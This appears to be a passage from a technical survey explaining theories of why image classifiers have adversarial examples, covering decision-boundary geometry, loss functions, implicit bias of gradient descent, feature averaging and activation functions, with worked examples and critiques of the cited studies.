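Suppose that each input has two coordinates. The first is −1 for every member of class A and 1 for every member of class B. The second has nothing to do with the class and varies around zero with a standard deviation of only 0.001. The obvious boundary is the vertical line through zero, which lies at a distance of 1 from a typical input. Now rotate this line by 89 degrees about the origin, so that it is almost horizontal. The score becomes

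$$x_1\cos 89^\circ + x_2 \sin 89^\circ \approx 0.0175\,x_1 + x_2 .$$

A member of class B gets a score of about 0.0175, give or take 0.001. The classifier mislabels it only if its second coordinate is more than 17 standard deviations below the mean, so the rotated line makes practically no mistakes on the data. But the boundary is now 57 times closer than before, and an attacker can change the label by lowering the second coordinate by 0.0175.

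Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt against the nearest-centroid classifier, which gives each input the label of the class whose average is closer. Its weight vector $b$, scaled to length 1, points from one class average to the other. The unit weight vector of any other linear classifier is

$$c = \cos(\delta)\, b + \sin(\delta)\, b^{\perp},$$

where $b^{\perp}$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $b$, and $\delta$ is the deviation angle. In the example, $\delta$ is 89 degrees.

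The deviation angle also measures how strong the adversarial examples are. Let $i$ and $j$ be the two class averages, and let $m(i)$ be the reflection of $i$ in the decision boundary, which is the nearest input with the opposite score. Tanay and Griffin define the adversarial strength as

$$s = \arctan\left(\frac{\|j-m(i)\|}{\|i-m(i)\|}\right).$$

If the reflection coincides with $j$, the strength is zero, and an attacker who crosses the boundary ends up with an average member of the other class. If the reflection is very close to $i$, the strength approaches 90 degrees. In the example, the average of class B is (1, 0) and its reflection is about (0.999, −0.035). When the boundary passes midway between the class averages, $s$ equals the deviation angle.

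A tilt costs little accuracy if it follows a direction in which the data hardly vary. For normally distributed data, Tanay and Griffin derive the share of inputs that change label when the boundary tilts from an angle $\theta$ to an angle $\theta'$:

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v}}\,\tan\theta'\right)-\arctan\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v}}\,\tan\theta\right)\right].$$

Here $v_z$ is the variance of the data along the direction of the tilt, and $v$ is the variance along the weight vector of the untilted boundary. If $v_z$ is a millionth of $v$, increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of inputs but brings the boundary about 6 times closer to a typical input. If $v_z$ is zero, the tilt changes no labels. So when the data have directions of low variance, any linear classifier can be tilted into one that performs about as well but has much stronger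 adversarial examples.

### Regularisation and overfitting

Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt of trained classifiers to overfitting, in which a classifier fits accidents of its training set. They had trained a support vector machine on images with a noisy left half and a black or white right half, and it had learned a boundary with no adversarial examples. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. Any classifier gets half of the noise images wrong, so the lowest possible error rate is 2.5%.

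With regularisation, the support vector machine left most of the unavoidable errors uncorrected, and its deviation angle was about 3 degrees. Without regularisation, it separated every training image, including the pure noise, by using chance differences between them. The deviation angle rose to 87 degrees, and barely visible, noise-like perturbations changed the label. A support vector machine maximises the smallest distance between the boundary and any training image, so the boundary gained a little distance from the noise images but lost nearly all its distance from the others.

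MNIST images of 3s and 7s gave a similar result. As Tanay and Griffin weakened the regularisation over seven levels, the deviation angle rose from 4 to 83 degrees. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level. At the three weakest levels, the training error approached zero, the test error rose, and the weights shifted towards directions in which the digits vary little, but not towards directions with no variation, which don't help fit the training set. Only the regularisation changed between runs, so this is good evidence that it controls the tilt in linear classifiers.

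Tilt can also occur without loss of test accuracy. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled each pixel before training, the classifier had a test error of 1.2%, slightly better than on raw pixels, but a deviation angle of about 86 degrees. Whitening, which rescales combinations of pixels to equal variance, gave a test error of 1.5% and an angle of 90 degrees. A perturbation of length about $10^{-18}$ was then enough to change the label. Rescaling magnifies the low-variance directions, so a weight that incurs only a small regularisation penalty can be very large when measured in pixels.

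Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks have a non-linear form of the same problem, because the perturbations that fool them also look like fine noise. They say they do not know how to regularise deep networks against it. The rescaling experiments suggest that this is hard because most of a network's weights act on learned features rather than pixels. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt along low-variance directions. This would explain its finding that training with stronger attacks brings adversarial examples closer to the image manifold, but other explanations of adversarial training predict the same result.

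### Random and worst-case directions

In the two-dimensional example, random noise would push an input across the tilted boundary almost as easily as an attack would. Real networks resist random noise much better than they resist attacks, and *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) derives how large the difference should be.

Take an input at distance $r$ from a flat boundary, and let $n$ be the unit vector that points straight at it. A move in another direction $v$, also of length 1, reaches the boundary after a distance of

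$$\frac{r}{|v\cdot n|}.$$

In $d$ dimensions, a random direction typically has $|v\cdot n|$ of about $1/\sqrt d$, so the distance to the boundary in that direction is about $\sqrt d\,r$. The same factor separates an attack from random noise in the linear argument.

Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who is limited to $m$ randomly picked directions but can choose the best combination of them. The distance to the boundary is then about $\sqrt{d/m}\,r$, where $r$ is the worst-case distance. If $m$ is 1% of $d$, this is only 10 times $r$, and a perturbation of that length may still be invisible. In one demonstration, the permitted directions were copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in various sizes and positions. Adding a faint mixture of these words made a network label a photograph "pineapple", although the picture looked unchanged.

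This explains the gap between random and adversarial perturbations, but it does not explain the size of the margin $r$. The ratio would be the same for a network with margins large enough to withstand every attack within the budget.

### Curvature

The ratio also holds for curved boundaries, as long as they curve gently. To measure the curvature, Fawzi and colleagues fit the largest possible ball against each point of the boundary between two classes, on whichever side has less room. The curvature $\kappa$ is one divided by the radius of the smallest such ball, so a flat boundary has $\kappa = 0$. The ratio stays within a constant factor of $\sqrt{d/m}$ if

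$$\kappa\, r \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{m}{d},$$

where $\zeta$ is close to 1 when $m$ is large. For an attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions, every ball needs a radius at least 500 times the margin.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four networks, two for small images and two for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They used 1,000 images for each network and random subspaces with as few as 1% of the dimensions. The average distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted value. They also plotted the boundary in two-dimensional slices through an image, each spanned by the worst-case direction and a random one. The boundary looked almost flat in these slices, except where the regions of several classes met.

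*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows that near a single image, the boundary is flat in some slices and strongly curved in others. A few strongly curved directions among thousands would hardly affect measurements in random subspaces, so the curved slices are compatible with the flatness measured there. The boundary near an image is probably flat in most directions and curved in some.

### Connected class regions

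The inputs that receive a given label could form a single connected region or many separate ones, like the pockets described by Szegedy and colleagues. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018) proved in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* that, for certain networks, each label's region must be connected if no layer has more units than the input has dimensions.

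The simplest case is a network with two inputs and two hidden leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative values instead of replacing them with zero. Such a layer normally bends and stretches the input plane without tearing it or folding one part onto another. The output layer divides the bent plane with a straight line, so each class occupies a single connected region of the original plane. A third hidden unit allows a class to occupy separate regions. When Nguyen and colleagues trained such networks on points in a plane where one class formed separate patches, two hidden units gave a roughly straight boundary, and three were enough to produce separate regions.

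Salvatore and colleagues read this work as an explanation of adversarial examples. If a network has to join all images of ships into one region, corridors labelled "ship" must run between them, and these may pass close to images of other things. But the theorem does not establish how close, and a space of 3,072 dimensions has plenty of room for corridors that avoid the data. Many image classifiers are also too wide for the theorem to apply. For example, a first layer with 64 filters, each applied at every position of a 32-by-32 image, produces 65,536 numbers from an input of 3,072.

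Salvatore and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Frossard and Soatto, *Empirical Study of the Topology and Geometry of Deep Networks*, which describes the regions as connected but not convex. In a non-convex region, the straight line between two images of the same class can pass through another class. The connectedness is evidence against isolated pockets, in agreement with what Goodfellow and colleagues found when they moved digits along a line. However, a connected region can have a boundary near every image or near none.

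### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, describe how training might bring a deep network's decision boundary close to the data. Natural images can be pictured as a flat sheet inside a cube, with cats and guacamole scattered over it. Shamir and colleagues argue that the boundary lies along this sheet, with shallow dimples that pass just below the cats and just above the guacamole, rather than cutting through the sheet like a wall between the two classes, as one might expect.

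Before training, the boundary has a random orientation. Where it passes above the sheet, the cats and the guacamole beneath it get the same label, so training pushes the boundary down towards the misclassified images, and it pushes the boundary up where it passes below the sheet. Because nearly every push is towards the sheet, the boundary soon lies close to it. A slower phase then forms the dimples that put each training image on the correct side. Training also makes the scores change steeply perpendicular to the sheet, because shallow dimples are then enough to separate the classes.

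The model predicts several known properties of adversarial examples. The perturbations are small because the boundary is close, and they look like noise because they move the image off the sheet rather than towards images of the other class. Adversarial training deepens the dimples, which requires sharper bends in the boundary and may reduce accuracy. As the dimples deepen, routes to the boundary along the sheet become shorter relative to routes off it, so perturbations start to resemble the target class.

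Shamir and colleagues also use the dimpled model to explain a surprising experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. A network trained only on adversarial images, each labelled with the attacker's wrong label, classified ordinary images well. In the model, the attack moves the cats below the boundary and the guacamole above it. A new boundary that separates the moved images by their wrong labels is therefore close to the original one.

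Small networks trained on a line of points in a plane, or on a flat sheet of points in a cube, visibly went through both phases. For a large network on CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues tracked the average distance from the test images to the boundary, which dropped within a few passes through the training data and then fluctuated. They note that the distance was already small before training, as the theorems on random networks would suggest. Much of the closeness in high dimensions can therefore be explained without a clinging phase.

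They also tested whether perturbations are perpendicular to the image manifold. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder and divided the length of each perturbation by the length of its component along the manifold. A high ratio means that the perturbation is nearly perpendicular. In a separate test, they restricted the attack to the manifold and measured how much larger the perturbations had to be.

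| Data | Dimensions of image and manifold | Length ratio for a random direction | Length ratio for adversarial perturbations | On-manifold distance relative to unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 and 16 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 and 128 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 and 3,584 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

The perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the manifold, but so is almost any direction when the manifold has so few dimensions. They were more perpendicular than random vectors only on CIFAR-10. Shamir and colleagues suggest that this was not true on MNIST because even a linear classifier can separate its digits.

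The restricted attacks also give the model little support. By the $\sqrt{d/m}$ rule of Fawzi and colleagues, confining an attack to a random subspace with as many dimensions as the manifold would multiply the distance by the ratio in the third column. The measured increase exceeded that ratio only on CIFAR-10. These results fit a boundary with no particular orientation to the manifold about as well as they fit one that training has laid along it.

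The approximate manifold is also crude. Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.88 between a CIFAR-10 image and its reconstruction by the autoencoder, while an adversarial perturbation needs a length of only about 0.3. Still, the directions it identifies have some visual meaning. Perturbations confined to them turned an 8 into a 2 by opening its loops, and gave an aeroplane the shape and colouring of a bird.

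In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argued for the broader idea that adversarial examples come from leaving the manifold, since low-dimensional data leave many directions that lead off it. Salvatore and colleagues object that this cannot be the full explanation, because adversarial examples also exist on the manifold. The dimpled model allows for these, but farther from the original input. Shamir and colleagues consider transfer between models the main open problem, and hope that the shared shape of the image manifold will explain it.

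### The dimension of perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues look at whole class regions instead of the boundary near one image. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with high confidence:

$$\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x) > 0.9\}.$$

They sample this set by starting from an image of random pixel values and following the gradient of the class's log-probability until the probability passes 0.9. This resembles PGD without a perturbation budget. They then estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways.

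The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_D$ of the samples along their principal axes:

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

This measure of dimension is 1 if all the variation lies along one axis, and $D$ if the variation is equal along every axis. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. In $d$ dimensions, this ratio exceeds a value $\mu$ with probability $\mu^{-d}$, so it exceeds 2 for half of the samples on a line but only about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. The estimate is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension.

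For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of a single class. The two-nearest-neighbour estimates were at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the images. An ordinary ImageNet network had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. CLIP, trained to match images with captions, gave similarly high values, even when the caption was a string of random letters.

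Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They propose it as the origin of adversarial examples. If the region for "cat" fills nearly all of input space, every image lies close to it.

To make this precise, they model the region as a solid $d$-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in a space of $D$ dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point is approximately

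$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac d6}-R\right\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, and the ellipsoid does not extend in $D-d$ of the directions, so each of these contributes its full 1/6. Within the other $d$ directions, only the distance beyond the ellipsoid's surface counts. For CIFAR-10 dimensions, the squared distance falls from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

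That is still much larger than an adversarial perturbation, since the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 per pixel value allows a squared length of at most about 3. The ellipsoid therefore shows why higher dimension should bring a class region closer, but not why it comes as close as it does in real networks.

The main evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks with a wide range of robust accuracies. They are from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. More robust networks had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, though even the most robust had participation ratios (a measure of dimension) of about 250. The squared distance from random noise to the manifold rose from nearly zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional. ImageNet models showed the same trends.

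The samples also began to look like real objects. A network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, classes with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Samples from a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, whose ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, still looked like noise.

### What the dimension estimates measure

A network's scores change continuously, so any image with a probability above 0.9 can change slightly in every direction and stay above 0.9. Strictly speaking, every perceptual manifold therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions, even those of the most robust networks. The estimates describe how widely the samples spread, which depends on how Salvatore and colleagues drew them.

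The samples start as random noise, which varies equally along all 3,072 axes. A million unaltered noise images would have an estimated participation ratio of about 3,063. An ordinary network becomes confident after tiny changes to such an image, so its samples are still almost the original noise, and a ratio of about 3,060 is to be expected. A small change also means a short measured distance. The two trends are therefore linked, and the distances are not fully independent support for the dimension estimates.

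Salvatore and colleagues repeated the procedure for one class, trucks, starting from natural images instead of noise. The distances were slightly shorter than those from noise, and the two were closely correlated across models. This supports the claim that class regions come close to natural images too, but they did not report a dimension for these samples. With an ordinary network, the procedure would change the photographs only slightly, so the samples would probably vary in much the same way as the photographs, with a participation ratio nearer 10 than 3,060.

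The comparison with people has a similar problem, because Salvatore and colleagues use natural images from a dataset in place of a human perceptual manifold. That manifold would contain every picture that a person would confidently call a cat, including drawings and noisy photographs, so the figure of 10 describes a collection of photographs rather than human perception. A photograph of a cat with a little noise added still looks like a cat to a person, whichever pixels the noise affects. The human set therefore also extends in every direction, although people would certainly reject the noise images that networks accept as cats.

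The evidence across networks is also correlational. None of the 18 networks was trained to reduce the dimension of its perceptual manifolds, so the study cannot establish whether a lower dimension causes robustness. Adversarial training might produce both. The fixed threshold of 0.9 could also narrow the set of samples by itself for robust networks, because they typically give correctly classified CIFAR-10 images a probability of 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. A better test would be to reduce the dimension directly during training and see whether robust accuracy rises.

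### From the position of a boundary to its cause

Saying that decision boundaries lie close to images restates the problem that margins are small. Geometrical accounts also describe which directions are vulnerable, how flat the boundary is and how far each class region extends, but they do not by themselves explain why training puts the boundary so close to the images.

Tanay and Griffin come closest to explaining why the boundary lies where it does, because they changed the regularisation and found that the boundary tilted, though only in linear classifiers. Shamir and colleagues propose a mechanism for deep networks, but their clearest demonstrations use data in two or three dimensions, and their measurements on photographs do not distinguish that mechanism from chance orientation of the boundary. The results of Fawzi and colleagues would hold for any sufficiently flat boundary, whatever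 produced it. Salvatore and colleagues compare networks that are already trained, so their measurements cannot show which part of training enlarged the class regions. Finding the cause would require varying the loss function or the training method and checking whether the boundary moves.

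## Model explanations: the loss function, the training method and overlapping features

Nearly all image classifiers learn by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. This loss puts most of its weight on examples the network gets wrong and almost none on those it gets right with confidence. Several researchers have argued that this imbalance leaves decision boundaries close to the training images.

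With two classes, a network turns its score $z$ for the correct label into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss is $-\log p$, and its slope is

$$\frac{dL}{dz} = -(1-p).$$

Each training step changes the weights in proportion to this slope, so an example's effect on the weights is proportional to $1-p$. When $p$ is 0.6, the loss is 0.51 and $1-p$ is 0.4. When $p$ is 0.999, both are about 0.001. Other things being equal, 400 examples of the second kind change the weights as much as one of the first. With more than two classes, the slope for the correct label's score is the same.

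A high probability does not require a large margin. Multiplying the weights and bias of a linear classifier by 17 can raise an example's probability $p$ from 0.6 to 0.999 without moving the decision boundary, so the margin stays the same. It also shrinks the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights about 400-fold.

### Evolutionary stalling

In *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks with BANG*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) attribute adversarial examples to what they call "evolutionary stalling". Early in training, the updates from a misclassified example move the decision boundary until the example is on the correct side. Its contribution to the updates then shrinks, and the examples that are still misclassified dominate. The correctly classified example therefore stays close to the boundary, where a small perturbation can push it back across.

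Their remedy, Batch Adjusted Network Gradients (BANG), enlarges the small gradients in each batch of training examples. If $g_i$ is the size of an example's gradient at some layer and $g_{\max}$ is the largest in the batch, BANG multiplies that example's contribution by

$$\left(\frac{g_{\max}}{g_i}\right)^{\rho_i}, \qquad \rho_i = \epsilon\left(1-\frac{g_i}{g_{\max}}\right).$$

In the experiments, $\epsilon$ is a setting between 0.78 and 0.86, not a perturbation budget. With $\epsilon = 0.8$ and gradients of 0.4 and 0.001, the smaller gradient is multiplied by about 119. The uncertain example then has about 3 times as much influence on training as the confident one, instead of 400 times.

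On MNIST, the fast gradient sign method found a misclassified image for about 90% of the digits with ordinary training, and for between 1.5% and 4.5% with BANG. On CIFAR-10, BANG reduced the attack's success rate from about 96% to between 34% and 46%. But Rozsa and colleagues report that almost all of the attack's failures on MNIST, and most of those on CIFAR-10, occurred because the gradient of the loss was zero at every pixel, so the attack had no direction in which to change the image. Croce and Hein later found the same problem in other defences.

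A second attack, which does not use the gradient of the loss, still succeeded on 94% to 99% of the MNIST digits, but it needed larger perturbations. The average largest change to a pixel rose from 122 on the ordinary network to between 147 and 204, on a scale of 255. However, this attack is a poor measure of the smallest perturbation that would work, because the fast gradient sign method needed only about 40 on the ordinary network.

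BANG had some effect that hidden gradients cannot explain. Under very heavy random noise, it lowered the share of digits that changed label from about 20% to 3%, although on CIFAR-10 the share fell only from 46.0% to 39.1%. Random noise is a much weaker test than an attack, so it is still unclear whether the margins grew. Applying BANG after ordinary training had finished also gave far less robustness than using it from the start. If stalled examples were the whole problem, restoring their influence on training should have helped then too, unless the extra training was too short.

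### The maximum-margin result

For linear classifiers, there is a theorem that seems to contradict evolutionary stalling. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, considered data that some linear classifier can separate without error. They proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, turns the weight vector towards the solution of

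$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad y_n\, w\cdot x_n \ge 1 \ \text{for every example } n,$$

where $y_n$ is 1 or −1. This is the linear support vector machine, which has the largest possible margin. Nothing in the loss function asks for a large margin. The preference comes from the training method, which makes it an implicit bias.

The shrinking gradient produces this bias. For a large score $z$, the pull $1-p$ is close to $e^{-z}$, so an example with a score of 5 pulls about 150 times as hard as one with a score of 10. When the weights have doubled, the scores are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary account for a growing share of each update, and they keep pushing the boundary away. By this reasoning, BANG could even harm a linear classifier, because it gives influence back to the distant examples.

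Under the theorem the boundary keeps moving, but it can move so slowly that the effect in practice is almost the same as stalling. Soudry and colleagues show that the gap between the current margin and the best possible one shrinks only as $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps. Halving the gap therefore means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The loss falls much faster, as $1/t$, so training can look finished when the margin is still poor.

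The maximum-margin result also depends on the loss and the optimiser. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, found that it holds for a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any power of the score, but not for losses with heavier tails. For the exponential loss, they improved the convergence rate to $\log t/\sqrt t$ by using growing steps to make up for the vanishing gradients. Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts its step sizes, has a different bias. Researchers have mostly used the maximum-margin result to explain why classifiers work well on new data, as *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes, rather than how robust they are.

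### Low-rank features and the intercept

Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, reached the opposite conclusion about margins, also for linear classifiers on separable data. Their classifier has an intercept $b$, so its score is $w\cdot x + b$. They assume that the data lie in a flat subspace, so that in certain perpendicular directions, numbered $k$, every example has the same coordinate $\Delta_k$. If $\gamma$ is the best possible margin, they prove that training with cross-entropy ends with a margin of at most

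$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{\gamma^2}+B^2\sum_k \Delta_k^2}},$$

where $B$ is the intercept after rescaling the classifier so that the nearest examples score 1 and −1.

Suppose there are two training examples, one of each class, at (9, 1) and (11, 1). The best boundary is the vertical line at 10, which has a margin of 1. In the limit, however, gradient descent finds $w = (1,-5)$ and $b = -5$. This classifier gives the two examples the correct scores of −1 and 1, but its boundary is only 0.2 away from them. The second coordinate has the largest weight even though it is the same for both classes. Tanay and Griffin described this kind of tilted boundary, but here it arises without overfitting.

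The two theorems agree once the intercept is taken into account. Soudry and colleagues left it out, but they note that if it is added in the usual way, as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1, gradient descent minimises $\|w\|^2+b^2$, whereas a support vector machine minimises $\|w\|^2$ alone. In the example, the vertical boundary needs an intercept of −10, which gives a total of 101, and the tilted boundary gives 51. The tilted boundary therefore has the largest possible margin in the space with the extra input, but not in the original space. Subtracting the average from the data first would move the examples to (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and gradient descent would find the best boundary.

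Nar and colleagues apply their theorem to neural networks by treating the outputs of the second-to-last layer as the data for a final linear classifier. They show that these outputs often have low rank, meaning that they vary along only a few of the available dimensions. In a small convolutional network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, the outputs lay in two dimensions when training used gradient descent with momentum. With Adam or batch normalisation (which rescales the activity of each layer during training), 20 of the 84 dimensions held almost all the variation.

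Low rank does not always produce a poor margin. The sum of the $\Delta_k^2$ is the squared distance from the origin to the subspace, so it is zero, and does no harm, if the subspace passes through the origin, whatever its dimension. A very large distance does no harm either, because $B$ shrinks as the distance grows. If the two examples were at height 100 instead of 1, the margin would be 0.995. The theorem identifies a defect of cross-entropy training, but its effect in a network depends on where the features lie relative to the origin. The theorem also concerns the margin in the last layer, and a large margin there can correspond to a tiny distance in pixel space.

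### Did the changed losses survive strong attacks?

As a remedy, Nar and colleagues propose differential training, which applies the loss to differences between examples of opposite classes:

$$\sum_{i,j}\log\left(1+e^{-w\cdot(x_i-y_j)}\right),$$

where $x_i$ and $y_j$ are examples of the two classes. A coordinate that is the same for both classes cancels in the subtraction. They proved that gradient descent on this loss converges to the maximum-margin direction for linear classifiers.

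In neural networks, this loss did not produce large margins in input space. Nar and colleagues suggest that the earlier layers still amplified small changes too much. They replaced the loss with a squared error that trains the network to score every pair of examples from opposite classes exactly 1 apart. When telling planes from horses, the network had a clean accuracy of 94.65% with the new loss and 93.65% with cross-entropy. With the new loss, PGD failed on most training and test images unless it changed them a lot. Accuracy also stayed much higher than with cross-entropy under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation using the network's raw scores.

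This is better evidence than the BANG experiments provide. A network trained to a score difference of 1 does not become extremely confident, so its gradients should not round to zero. The gradients could still mislead an attack in other ways, and two standard attacks on one two-class problem are a much weaker test than AutoAttack on all ten classes. Even if the robustness is real, its cause is unclear, because the successful loss uses both pairs and squared error. The version that used pairs with a logistic loss failed, which suggests that the squared error accounts for much of the robustness. Nar and colleagues expect other well-known losses to have the same problem as cross-entropy with low-dimensional features.

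### Implicit bias towards fragile networks

In a network with a hidden layer, the preference for large margins can itself produce fragility. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied two-layer ReLU networks and gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier theorems show that once such a network classifies all its training data correctly, gradient flow on the logistic loss leads towards a solution of the problem

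$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad y_n f_\theta(x_n)\ge 1 \ \text{for every example } n,$$

or at least to a point that meets the first-order conditions for a solution. Here $f_\theta$ is the network's score. The problem favours networks that achieve a score of 1 with the smallest possible parameters. For a linear classifier without an intercept, this is the same as maximising the distance from the nearest example to the boundary. For a network with a hidden layer, it is not.

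Vardi and colleagues illustrate the difference with perpendicular inputs. There are 10,000 training examples in 10,000 dimensions, and example $i$ has the value 100 in coordinate $i$ and zero everywhere else. Half the examples are positive and half are negative. Each network has one hidden unit per training example, which adds its output to the score if that example is positive and subtracts it if that example is negative.

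In the first network, each unit has a weight of 0.02 on its own coordinate and a bias of −1. The unit outputs 1 on its own example. On any other example, its value before the ReLU is −1, well below the threshold of zero. Changing a label takes a perturbation of length at least 50, half the length of the input.

In the second network, the weight is 0.01 and the bias is zero. Every example still gets the right score, and the parameters are smaller, so margin maximisation favours this network. But each unit is now exactly at its threshold for all the other examples. An attacker can take a positive example and add 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to negative examples. Each negative unit then outputs only 0.0004, but together they lower the score by 2, from 1 to −1. The perturbation has length 2.8.

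The general theorem covers $m$ training examples of length $\sqrt d$ that are nearly perpendicular and divided between the classes in fixed proportions. Some network classifies these examples robustly, so that changing any predicted label takes a perturbation of length proportional to $\sqrt d$. Yet every network that meets the first-order conditions, however many hidden units it has, has adversarial examples at a distance of order $\sqrt{d/m}$. A single perturbation, with its sign reversed for one of the classes, works for the whole training set.

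The theorem limits the number of examples to roughly $d$ divided by the largest inner product between two of them. For random inputs this is only about $\sqrt d$, far fewer than in any real image collection. Vardi and colleagues extended the result to larger datasets in which only a limited subset of the examples lies exactly at the margin. They also trained networks on up to $d^{1.5}$ random inputs. At least 92% of the examples were at or near the margin, and one small perturbation still changed the predicted label of all of these. However, the inputs had random labels, so there was no pattern to learn, and training continued until the loss was below $10^{-30}$, long after ordinary training would have stopped.

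### Feature averaging

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes what the hidden units of such a network learn when the data do contain patterns. The data form $k$ clusters with perpendicular centres of length $\sqrt d$. The clusters are divided between a positive and a negative class, so one class can contain several, as "animal" might include cats, dogs and horses. Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent points every positive unit towards the average of all the positive centres, and every negative unit towards the average of the negative ones. A robust network would instead give each cluster its own unit.

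The averages are enough to classify clean data almost perfectly, but an attacker can turn a positive classification negative by subtracting a little of every positive centre and adding a little of every negative one. Because each centre contributes to the change in the score, the perturbation needs a length of only about $\sqrt{d/k}$ for $d$ dimensions and $k$ clusters. A network with a separate unit for each cluster could withstand perturbations of length proportional to $\sqrt d$. With 3,072 dimensions and 10 clusters, and ignoring noise in the data, the attack needs a perturbation of length 17.5, whereas the midpoint between two centres is 39 away from either.

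The proof assumes that $d$ grows at least as fast as $k^{10}$, that the initial weights are very small and that the second layer is fixed. Li and colleagues say these conditions may be stricter than necessary. They also observed averaging in a simulation with 10 clusters and 3,072 dimensions, far fewer than $k^{10}$.

They also proved that gradient descent finds a robust solution if the labels identify the cluster instead of just the class. To test this on images, they trained ResNet18, an 18-layer network, on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks trained on all ten labels, with their outputs merged into two classes afterwards, were more accurate under PGD attacks than networks trained on two labels.

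This result shows that changing the labels can change robustness, but it doesn't show that averaging was the cause. The direct evidence of averaging on CIFAR-10 comes from a network in which only the last two layers were new, and the earlier layers were taken from a network already trained on CIFAR-10. Training with all ten CIFAR-10 labels also doesn't make a network robust, since ordinary classifiers are trained this way and have almost no robust accuracy. Networks might average further clusters within each class, but the experiment did not test this.

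### Changing the activation function

Averaging is not inevitable even with two labels. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, studied nearly the same data and replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version, in which a unit with weights $w$ outputs

$$\frac{\max(0,\,w\cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}} .$$

With $p=1$ this is an ordinary ReLU. A larger $p$ reduces the output when the input and the weights point in different directions. If both have length 1, the output is the cosine of the angle between them, raised to the power $p$.

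Suppose a class has 25 clusters. The average direction has a cosine of 0.2 with each centre, so a unit pointing that way responds weakly to all 25. A unit that points at one centre responds with 1 to that cluster and 0 to the others.

| Power $p$ | Averaging unit, response to each cluster | Averaging unit, total over 25 clusters | Single-cluster unit, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 1 |
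| 2 | 0.04 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.2 | 1 |

For the same weight length, averaging the centres gives a larger total response than using them individually with the ordinary ReLU ($p=1$), but a smaller one with $p=3$. This comparison leaves out most of the training process, but it fits Min and Vidal's conjecture that gradient flow learns averages when $p=1$ and individual centres when $p$ is at least 3 (and not too large).

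Min and Vidal proved how robust the two resulting classifiers would be. For centres of length 1 and $K$ clusters in total, the averaging classifier fails at a perturbation length of about $1/\sqrt K$, while the other fails at about 0.71 regardless of the number of clusters. They conjectured that training finds these classifiers and supported this with simulations. Li and colleagues later proved the conjecture for ReLU networks in their own setting. Min and Vidal also report that shallow networks with the new activation function were much more robust on real datasets.

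If the conjecture is right, gradient descent and the logistic loss are not enough on their own to cause fragility on such data, because they produce a fragile network with one activation function and a robust network with another.

### Superposition

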